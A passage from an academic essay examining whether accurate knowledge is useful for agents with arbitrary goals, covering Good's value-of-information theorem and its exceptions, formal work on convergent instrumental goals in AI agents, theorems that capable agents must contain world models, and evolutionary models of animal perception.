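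The theorem also relies on the agent's own probabilities, which could be badly wrong. Suppose the agent believes the test is 80 per cent accurate when it is 40 per cent accurate. It expects 8 from looking but will average 4, which is less than the payment it gave up. This doesn't contradict Good, because he showed only that the agent will expect to benefit. The usefulness premise is about how likely agents are to succeed, so it also requires the agent's opinion of its evidence to be roughly right.

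Good also assumes part of what Kornblith wanted to establish. Kornblith asked why anyone should want a mind that reasons well. Good's agent already reasons perfectly from its evidence, and the theorem gives it a reason to look for more evidence.

### Where looking can hurt

Wheeler describes it as lore among followers of this approach that nobody should ever turn down free information, and that apparent exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false as it stands. Which view is right depends on how broadly one defines "cost".

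If the 80 per cent test costs 3, the agent can expect 8 − 3 = 5 from it and should take the payment of 6 instead. Ahmed and Salow include time and lost opportunities among the costs, so Good did not mean that people should gather all the information they can regardless of the time it takes or what they give up.

Preferences about one's own beliefs can also make learning unattractive. Suppose the agent values the suspense of not knowing where the prize is at 5. The perfect test would add 4 to what it can expect from the boxes but spoil the suspense, so it would rather not look. Max is in this position with his television series, and real people sometimes refuse information for similar reasons. Ahmed and Salow protect the theorem by defining "free" to exclude anything the agent counts as a cost. The theorem then holds for every utility function, but it is less informative about agents whose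 goals we don't know, because which observations are free depends on the agent's utility function.

Other agents may react to what an agent knows. Suppose the owner of the boxes halves both the prize and the payment for anyone who takes the test. Even a perfect test then brings in only 5. Good's fourth assumption rules out this case, because taking the test changes what the acts lead to.

In a stranger case from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the reaction comes before the agent learns anything. Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, wants only paperclips. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave her 100 of them if it foresaw that she would hand one back today. If she doesn't know what it foresaw, she hands one back, because doing so is a sign that she has the 100, and she ends up with 99. If she is told what it foresaw, handing one back would give her no new evidence, so she doesn't. The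 predictor would have foreseen this, so she ends up with none. Gallow calculates that Sia should be willing to give up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, which would leave her with 9. The case assumes that she chooses whatever she would be most glad to learn she had chosen, a rule that many decision theorists reject. Ignorance also helps her only because she can't commit in advance to handing the paperclip back. If she could, she would end up with 99 even after hearing the prediction.

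The remaining exceptions fit the lore about hidden costs less well, because nobody charges the agent anything or reacts to what it does.

Some agents have imprecise probabilities, which are ranges they use when they have too little evidence to settle on one number. If the safe payment is lowered to 4, opening a box, which is worth 5, becomes the best choice. A stranger who has seen inside the boxes offers to say where the prize is. The agent has no idea how honest he is and allows any probability from 0 to 1 that he is telling the truth. If he says "left", the probability that the prize is on the left equals the probability that he is telling the truth, so it too could now be anything from 0 to 1. A cautious agent that judges each option by the worst case within its range would value either box at 0 and take the payment. It would do the same if he said "right". The agent therefore knows that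 listening will reduce what it can expect from 5 to 4, whatever he says. Ahmed and Salow report that Good himself raised the problem of imprecise probabilities in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. They add that some other rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities may preserve a weak version of the theorem.

Risk aversion causes trouble for Good's proof only when it goes beyond what a utility function can represent. The proof still applies to someone who is risk-averse because she values a second million dollars less than the first. It runs into trouble with a pattern of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars.

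| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but prefer D, which is certain to pay a million, to C. No utility function can produce both preferences. Suppose such a person can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If it isn't, A is the same gamble as C, and B pays a certain million, as D does. Both choices are then between the same gamble and a certain million. If she prefers the gamble, she abandons D. If she prefers the million, she abandons A. If she is indifferent, she is open to abandoning either. So in at least one of the two choices, the information can only move her away from the option she now prefers.

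Some decision theorists, including Lara Buchak, have developed theories on which such preferences are rational. Ahmed and Salow explain that someone who takes this view might refuse evidence because evidence for a claim can turn up even when the claim is false, which makes learning a little a gamble. Critics reply that a bookmaker could charge such a person a dollar to withhold the information. Defenders answer that hardly anyone meets bookmakers like that. Bostrom gives a similar answer about inconsistent beliefs.

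Finally, an agent may doubt that it will handle the evidence properly. Suppose it knows that a test is only 55 per cent accurate, but also knows that it will treat the test as 80 per cent accurate once it sees the result. It will then give up a payment of 6 to open the indicated box, which is worth only 5.5. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's theorem requires the agent to be sure in advance that it will update correctly. They cite work by John Geanakoplos in which forgetfulness and wishful thinking also make information harmful. Good's theorem is therefore least useful for agents that reason badly, such as Kornblith's buyer with the pleasant mind.

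### A glance at an unmarked clock

Even an agent that updates perfectly might have reason not to look, if its observations are inexact. Ahmed and Salow borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, the agent can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three numbers are even, so the evidence favours an even number although the true number is odd. Wherever the hand is, a glance favours the wrong answer about whether its number is odd or even.

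Two bets cost 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, the agent values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. After looking, it values the losing bet at about 67 cents, buys it and loses 60 cents. Since the agent can work this out beforehand, it would do better not to look.

The problem arises only if the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. If it knew that its evidence was "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53, because no other position produces that evidence. Some philosophers think that people can always tell what their evidence is. The problem also disappears if a glance makes the agent confident enough of the true position. If it gave 53 a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring position 0.1, it would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow claim only that a seemingly obvious principle depends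 on how perception works, not that anyone sees clocks in the way that causes the problem.

They propose the safer principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Suppose a machine can open whichever box contains the prize without telling the agent which one. The agent gets 10, just as it would with a perfect test, but it doesn't need to know where the prize is before the machine acts. The principle holds because an agent that can make its act depend on the answer can also choose the same act for every answer, so it keeps all its original options and gains new ones.

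Kornblith's argument does not separate having true beliefs from having actions that are connected to the facts. That connection improves an agent's prospects, and true beliefs are one way to get it. Thermostats have it without beliefs, at least on most accounts. A person choosing between boxes could also have it without knowing which one holds the prize, if a machine opened the right box for them. People rarely have such a machine, so they usually have to find out where the prize is.

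### Agents with random desires

Good's theorem applies to one agent at a time. Bostrom's prediction is about agents with unknown goals, so supporting it requires showing how many of them would choose to gather information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) addresses this question.

Tarsney describes an agent's situation with a decision tree. The tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event with fixed probabilities occurs, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, and it produces a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome.

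Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function. He doesn't claim that engineers will build systems with random goals. The function meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't make it more or less probable, so no outcome is favoured. No range of utilities has zero probability. And the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others, since an agent indifferent between all outcomes would have no goals.

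A convergent instrumental goal is then a ranking of the situations an agent could put itself in. The ranking is weakly convergent if, for any two ranked options, a randomly selected agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to.

In the two-box example, an agent without a test has three acts: open the left box, open the right box or take the payment. With a test that can point left or right, the agent can choose one of the three acts for each result, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 strategies. In three of these, the agent does the same thing whatever the result, so it still has every lottery it had without the test. In this model, a utility function ranks a situation by the best lottery available in it, and adding lotteries can't make the best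 one worse. So no utility function ranks taking a free test below declining it.

Tarsney notes how close this is to Good's theorem. The box example also shows why the content of the goal doesn't matter. An agent that wants the empty box can use the 80 per cent test too, by opening the box that the test doesn't point to. Its chance of getting what it wants rises from 0.5 to 0.8, just as it does for an agent that wants the prize.

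With a perfect test, the agent can guarantee any of the three outcomes: the prize, the payment or an empty box. Tarsney calls this absolute power. Ignoring ties, each outcome is the favourite of a third of random agents. Agents who most want the prize or the empty box are strictly better off with the test. Those who most want the payment are indifferent, since they can take it without the test. Tarsney's random agents toss a coin when two options are equally good, so half of this last group take the test, which brings the total to 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 of all agents. If there were any charge for the test, however small, the whole group would decline it.

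Tarsney also identifies a kind of power that every random agent would choose, and would give something up to get. It lets the agent improve on its previous lotteries in every direction, so that whatever it wants becomes more likely. Information sometimes does this, but he claims only that it never reduces the set of available lotteries. He applies the same reasoning to cognitive improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. This makes Good's theorem more relevant to Kornblith's question, because an agent deciding whether to think harder can treat the result of that thinking as the result of a test.

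He admits that such comparisons describe few real choices exactly, because almost every real option closes off something that another would have left open, and information is almost never completely free. He still thinks the results are useful as approximations, much as models of endlessly repeated games are useful to economists.

### No ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no score can measure how useful every situation would be to an agent with unknown goals, because no convergent goal ranks every pair of situations.

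His proof works for three or more outcomes, and four are enough to show the idea. In one situation, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it raises the probability of a good one. An agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the good one. Which situation a random agent is more likely to prefer therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, which Tarsney's three conditions don't specify.

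As with power, the usefulness of knowledge can depend on an agent's goals. A free test is never worse than no test, but an agent often has to choose between learning one thing and learning another. An easy-to-please agent has more use for a warning about the worst option, and a hard-to-please one for a tip about the best, so neither piece of information is more useful to agents in general. The same limit applies when the usefulness premise is used to compare minds. A mind that is more accurate about some things and no worse about anything else is at least as good for any goal, provided that the accuracy is free. If two minds are accurate about different things, which one an agent should want depends on its goals.

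### Gallow's less convergent agents

A year earlier, Gallow had used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of convergent goals and found that most of them failed. He accepts that cognitive enhancement and the other goals might well be useful to have, but he examines whether agents will pursue them. Thorstad credits him with this distinction. Gallow warns against assuming that learning would have little downside for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this would be an assumption about its desires.

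Gallow assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. On average no world does better than any other, high numbers are as likely as low ones, and the number for one world gives no information about the number for another. The worlds include what Sia did, so she may care whether she looked in the box as well as what was in it.

For any two acts in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But when there are three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be the best. Suppose one act leads to a known world and another leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. The value of the second act is the average of two random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. The first act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing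 the act that leaves least to chance, and 33 and 29 per cent chances of choosing the others.

He finds three biases in Sia's choices. She tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow her more choices later, and, in many simple decisions, acts that keep her desires as they are. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, and concludes that we shouldn't think she is more likely than not to choose it. If anything, he thinks, enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she will do once she is cleverer. If she only wants to fetch a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, improving her mind first would delay her.

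This is consistent with Good and Tarsney because the results rest on different assumptions about what Sia can care about. If she is offered the boxes with a free, perfect test and can care about having looked, then looking and ignoring the result no longer leads to the same world as not looking. Taking the test now rules out the worlds in which she never looked, so the proof that a free test can't hurt doesn't apply.

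A simplified version of Gallow's method shows how much this matters. Suppose Sia cares about which of the three outcomes she gets and perhaps about whether she looked first. The table gives the probability that she prefers each option when her desires are set by random numbers, leaving out exact ties between outcomes. The last row also assumes that the random numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

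| How much looking matters to Sia | Prefers to look | Indifferent | Prefers not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Very slightly, and as likely to please as to displease her | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| So much that her desire for an outcome after looking is unrelated to her desire for it without looking | 64% | 0% | 36% |

In the last row, Sia might love winning the prize after looking and hate winning it without looking. She is still more likely than not to look, because looking gives her more plans to choose from, which is one of the biases Gallow found. But over a third of random agents refuse free information, compared with none in the first row. The boxes and the test are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how desires are assigned.

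The main objection to Gallow's argument came from commenters on an earlier draft, which he posted on LessWrong. They said that worlds with features in common shouldn't have unrelated values, since an agent that likes one world will probably like a very similar one. Gallow agreed that his way of spreading probabilities over desires was the right thing to question. He had chosen the most natural method he could think of, and wanted to know what critics would use instead. Tarsney's answer to a related worry fits the middle row of the table. He accepts that an agent might have an aversion to a particular kind of action, and that nothing would then be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction is as likely as an aversion, so the weaker kinds of convergence may well still hold.

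A commenter on LessWrong also argued that Gallow was making the wrong comparison. Random desires are as likely to favour the plan "take the payment without looking" as the plan "look, then open the indicated box". But whether Sia looks depends on how her best plan begins, and nine of her twelve possible plans begin with looking. The commenter imagined an agent that can make small changes to the world over a million steps. If it spends the first step on better technology, each later change can be ten times as large. Almost all the best plans could begin that way, even though any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred.

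Gallow replied that the biases he describes conflict here. More plans begin with the improvement, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter's example can avoid the second effect if everything in it is predictable. Real cognitive enhancement would be less predictable, but an agent can expect a discovery to help without knowing what it will be, just as it can expect a test to help without knowing which box the test will point to. The bias against uncertain acts arises because Gallow averages unrelated values, so it too depends on how he assigns desires.

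The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we are totally ignorant of an AI system's goals, but they consider the question open. They suggest that stronger results might come from assuming more about the system's environment or its goals. A commenter on LessWrong argued that any distribution over possible goals is arbitrary except the one that our training methods actually produce. If so, whether knowledge is useful for "almost any goal" depends partly on which goals real agents end up with, and no theorem about random desires can establish that.

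## Theorems on what competent agents must have learned

Good, Tarsney and Gallow start their proofs from what an agent wants and ask whether it would choose to learn. Another kind of proof starts from what an agent can do, and concerns whether it could reliably achieve many different goals without accurate information about its environment. If it couldn't, then that sort of success requires accuracy, whether or not the agent chose to be accurate.

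Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem (1970) was an early attempt to prove what competent agents must have learned. People usually summarize it as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows much less, because it counts an agent as a model even if the agent does the same thing in every situation. A heater stuck on would count as a model of a room if it happened to keep the room's temperature steady.

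Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result. If an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, someone can work out how its environment behaves just by setting it goals and watching what it does. The agent's choices therefore imply an accurate world model.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

In the theorem, an environment has a finite number of states and a finite number of actions, with at least two actions. When the agent takes an action in a state, each possible next state has a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A full list of these probabilities is enough to predict the results of any plan. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of that list.

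A goal consists of one or more sub-goals to be achieved in order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Each sub-goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. It does best if it correctly judges which is more likely to work.

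The failure rate δ limits how far an agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed with probability at least 0.6. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's design or training, and it doesn't require the consistent preferences that Omohundro expects advanced systems to have.

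### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by making the agent choose between two sub-goals that it can't achieve together. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot first presses a blue or a red button, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. It has as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes, so its chance of success depends only on the door and its choice of button.

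| k | Chance of at most k openings (blue) | Chance of more than k openings (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Blue |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Blue |

If we set the goal with increasing values of k, a perfect agent will switch from red to blue at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3 for the door's probability. A perfect agent would switch at a different k if the true probability were below about 0.26 or above about 0.35.

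An imperfect agent reveals less, because with δ = 0.5 it may press the worse button as long as that button's chance of success is at least half the better one's. It could then switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes reduce this uncertainty, because the proportion of successful pushes tends to get closer to the true probability.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate always satisfies

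|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error when P = 0.5. Each push adds two sub-goals and pressing the button adds one, so a depth of 51 corresponds to 25 pushes.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The possible error halves when an agent can achieve goals roughly four times as deep. The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but it must be as accurate as the perfect agent in the first row because it maintains that success rate on much deeper goals.

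The theorem is easiest to state for an agent that can achieve every goal up to depth n, but for each probability, the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like the ones about the door.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience gathered through random actions, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave the agents either-or goals and compared the probabilities implied by the agents' choices with the true ones. The table shows some of the average errors.

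| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 100 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Setting deeper goals helped much less when the agents had little experience. This makes sense, because 500 steps allow only about five trials of each of the 100 combinations of 20 states and 5 actions, and no series of questions can reveal what an agent never learned.

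No matter how much they were trained, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. The errors were smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4 per cent, and they shrank at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

However, these agents had explicit world models and used them to plan. Because it relied only on their choices, the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. The evidence that an agent built without a model will acquire one comes from the proof, not the experiment.

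### Agents that care only about the next step

The error bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1. That might have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. They proved that no method can recover a world model from the choices of such an agent, even one that is perfect at every goal of this kind. The agent's behaviour is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single probability in the environment.

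Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers and wants food at the next step. If the left lever produces food with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.5, the agent should pull the left. It should do the same if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. If it wants to avoid food, it should pull the right lever in both cases. Its choices show which lever is more likely to produce food, but not how likely either is to do so.

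The proof uses an even simpler case, in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever those effects are, so an agent can choose optimally without knowing anything about them.

An agent that cares only about the next step may therefore still need some true information, since it has to choose the better lever when there is one. Kornblith's toaster buyer is in much the same position if she buys only once. She needs to know which toaster is better but not how long either will last. Suppose instead she wants toast every morning for ten years on a fixed budget. She might buy a cheap toaster and replace it when it breaks, or buy an expensive one and hope it lasts. To choose well between many such plans, she needs to know roughly how likely each toaster is to break.

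### Many goals and long goals

The agent with the levers can be good at many goals, since it may aim for any set of next states. But none of its choices would change if its estimate were slightly wrong. With long goals, some choices would change, because the agent has to compare different numbers of successes.

Like long goals, choices about the very next observation can require accurate probabilities if the alternatives vary finely enough. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe. An agent offered a bet at even odds should bet that an event will happen whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so the bet doesn't distinguish the two. But suppose the agent must choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and it makes this choice for ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up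 to 0.95. If the event has a probability of 0.72, a perfect agent bets on the event over the seven lotteries with chances of 0.65 or less and enters the other three. Choosing the event seven times out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for its probability.

An agent with only one goal may need much less information, however long it pursues that goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, start by treating all possible environments as equally likely. They prove that learning which action a perfect agent takes in each state to maximize a single reward then gives us exactly S × log₂ A bits of information about the environment, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

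For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently, and computers often use 64 bits to store a single number. The amount of information is the same for every reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent adds up its rewards over a few steps or forever.

Harwood and colleagues study single rewards partly because they find the goals in the earlier theorem unnatural. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a description of ordinary tasks, since few agents need to press a button and then make a door open at most three times out of ten. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of goals would also be sufficient, but it is less clear how much accuracy everyday goals require.

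These results support a narrower claim than Kornblith's, which covers anyone who wants anything. Having a desire doesn't make an agent good at satisfying it, and the theorem applies only to agents that are good at achieving many goals, including long ones. An agent with one simple desire could satisfy it perfectly by having the right habit in each state. The chess robot also has one final goal, but chess has an enormous number of positions, and winning involves many smaller goals that differ from game to game, so the robot comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

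The theorem can still help Kornblith if we add that people's goals are varied and unpredictable. Someone who doesn't know what she will want next year has reason to want to be able to achieve many different things. If that ability requires accurate information, she has reason to want the information too. This version of the usefulness premise relies on the variety and unpredictability of her goals rather than on the mere fact of wanting something.

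The theorem also limits what a mixed mind could do. Suppose the man who overrates his popularity can get a new bench for his street either by winning a vote or by raising a certain sum himself. Above some amount, he should switch to relying on the vote. If he chooses well in enough such cases, his choices will imply an accurate estimate of his support, whatever he tells himself.

### Adapting to new environments

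Two of the researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had proved a related theorem in 2024. They showed that an agent that continues to do well under enough changes to its environment, such as faults or deliberate interventions, must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. If two lights in a control room always come on together, an agent can make perfect plans by predicting both, even if it doesn't know which one switches on the other. But if someone unscrews the first bulb, the agent needs to know which light switches on the other to predict whether the second will still come on.

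Both theorems assume that we already know the agent's goals. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), nobody can infer both an agent's goals and its world model from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that walks away from food may dislike it or may expect to find more elsewhere.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

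The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and can always see the state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The guarantee holds for an agent that chooses at random only if its failure rate is below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin to choose between the two buttons. Its chance of success would always be at least half the best possible, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker. For a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 and P = 0.5, allowing random choice raises the largest possible error from 0.10 to about 0.18. Cifuentes compares this to computing, where solving a problem with a randomised method often takes less understanding of it than solving it without chance.

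More surprisingly, the result about hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states and not what the agent observes. In the door example, a robot without sensors could wander at random until it had pushed the door ten times, and it might succeed without ever knowing it had. But it would still have to press the right button at the start, which would require knowing how likely the door was to open.

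Cifuentes points out that an agent wouldn't need to know the underlying environment if its goals concerned only its own observations. If everything always looks the same, every such goal is either trivial or impossible. He adds that random wandering works only because the agent has unlimited time, so the result might not hold for agents with limited time.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each needs only two alternatives, such as the door opening three times in a row or staying shut seven times in a row.

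Nayebi's results also cover randomised agents with limited observations, and they require only a low average failure rate. They apply to memory too. Suppose two different histories lead to the same present observation, but an agent should make opposite bets after them. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it will lose at least one of the bets more often than it should. An agent that rarely makes such mistakes must remember the difference. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

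### What a capable agent need not know

The error bound is loosest for rare events, relative to their probability. If an event has probability 0.01, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 can be wrong by about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

This matters for cases like Stich's traveller. If one flight in ten million crashes, the bound becomes as small as the risk only for goals of depth 20 million or so. The theorem's measure of competence is how often an agent succeeds, and ignoring a tiny risk hardly affects that. But a crash would kill the traveller, so he may need to know about risks that an agent can ignore and still count as competent under the theorem.

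Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticize the assumption that one failure rate applies to all of an agent's goals. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses without randomness and considers only its goal and the present state will exceed any fixed failure rate on goals of some depth. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but such an agent can't keep meeting the theorem's conditions as that maximum increases.

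They add that one badly understood part of the environment can ruin an agent's worst-case score even if the agent rarely goes there. They instead test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices must imply an accurate probability for it, though this shows nothing about other transitions. In a maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were put where it had passed the test, but it often went round in circles when a pen and paper were put where it had failed.

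The test requires a good estimate of the true probability beforehand. We can therefore use it to check whether an agent understands something we already understand, but not to learn anything new about the environment.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, reach a similar conclusion about robots in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They prove that an agent able to carry out a set of intentions, such as picking up a block, must have a partial world model that covers the relevant actions. The model doesn't have to be accurate about anything else. These results are consistent with trained networks performing well on familiar tasks but having incoherent world models.

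### Does an implied model count as belief?

Kornblith's argument is about beliefs, but the theorems are about information that an observer can extract from an agent's choices. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that people can regard even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

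A robot that followed a gigantic table listing the best action for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem. We could work out from its choices how often the door opens, but no entry in the table would be about that. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that these theorems extract the model by comparing what an agent does on different tasks. The information about the door lies in the pattern of the robot's choices across many goals, most of which it may never pursue.

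The robot has a belief about the door if believing something means being disposed to act as though it were true, but probably not if a belief must be a distinct state that the agent can use in reasoning. Ahmed and Salow's box-opening machine also connected an agent's act to the facts without giving the agent knowledge, but it dealt with only one question, whereas a capable agent's choices must reflect the facts about many.

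The theorem also doesn't require the reliable mind that Kornblith thinks we have reason to want. The probabilities in the theorem's environments never change, so an agent could have the right information from the start and never learn anything. It could even have acquired its table by luck. In a changing world, an agent would have to keep its information up to date, so a reliable way of learning would matter more.

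One version of the theorem comes closer to ordinary beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that wrongly expected the door to open half the time would switch buttons at k = 5 instead of 3, and the method would return 0.5. It is easier to regard 0.5 as something the robot believes, but it is false. This version assumes only that the agent acts consistently on its model, which doesn't make the model accurate.

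## Evolutionary models of accurate and useful perception

An agent can act consistently on a false model of its surroundings, but an animal that did so might not live long. Quine wrote in 1969 that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Many philosophers have agreed. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, quotes Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true.

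In the 2021 passage that McGrath criticizes, Kornblith relied on this remark when he said that survival sets the standard of reliability for knowledge. His view assumes that animals survive partly because their beliefs are true, which is the usefulness premise applied to a single goal, survival. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, so one way to test the premise is to model which kinds of mind would help animals leave the most descendants.

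### Jumpy mice

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, denies that selection generally favours true beliefs. He describes experiments in which John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. The rat behaves as though it believes that anything with that taste will make it very ill. Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats comes from infections that they didn't get from distinctive food. If so, this innate strategy usually leads to a false belief. Selection could still have favoured it, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food but may die from eating a poisonous one.

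In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich argued more generally that a mind that infers danger from very slight evidence will be wrong more often than one that waits for more evidence, but that "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry".

Nanay illustrates this with two mice. The jumpy mouse runs from anything that approaches, even the shadow of a plane. The calm mouse runs only if the thing smells like a cat and has visible whiskers, so it misses some cats. Suppose that a false alarm reduces a mouse's chances of reproducing by 1 unit and a missed cat reduces them by 100.

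| | A cat is there | No cat is there |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse runs | 0 | −1 |
| The mouse stays | −100 | 0 |

Suppose also that 10 out of every 100 approaching things are cats, and that the calm mouse notices 8 of them. It judges 98 of the 100 correctly but loses 200 by missing the other two cats. The jumpy mouse judges only 10 correctly but loses just 90, so selection favours it. If only 1 in 100 were a cat, the jumpy mouse would lose 99 and the calm one an average of 20. With these figures, the jumpy mouse does better only where more than 1 in 21 approaching things is a cat.

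Nanay uses a distinction from Peter Godfrey-Smith to explain why calling either mouse "reliable" is ambiguous. Most of the jumpy mouse's beliefs about cats are false, but it never misses a real cat. The calm mouse never believes in a cat that isn't there, but it misses a fifth of the real ones. An animal that tries harder to avoid one kind of mistake will usually make more of the other, and which kind matters more depends on where it lives.

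### Caution without false belief

The high cost of missing a cat gives a mouse reason to run at slight risks, but it can do so without believing that a cat is there. If P is the probability of a cat, the mouse should run whenever

P × 100 > (1 − P) × 1

which is true if P is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

A third mouse notices the same signs as the calm one but also knows how common cats are and how often it overlooks them. If 10 in 100 approaching things are cats and the mouse notices no signs, the probability that a cat is approaching is 2/92, or about 2 per cent, so the mouse runs anyway. If 1 in 100 is a cat, that probability is about 0.2 per cent, so the mouse stays. The table gives each mouse's average loss per 100 approaches.

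| Mouse | 10 cats in 100 approaches | 1 cat in 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Always believes there is a cat | 90 | 99 |
| Believes there is a cat only if it notices the signs | 200 | 20 |
| Judges the probability correctly and runs if it is above 1/101 | 90 | 20 |

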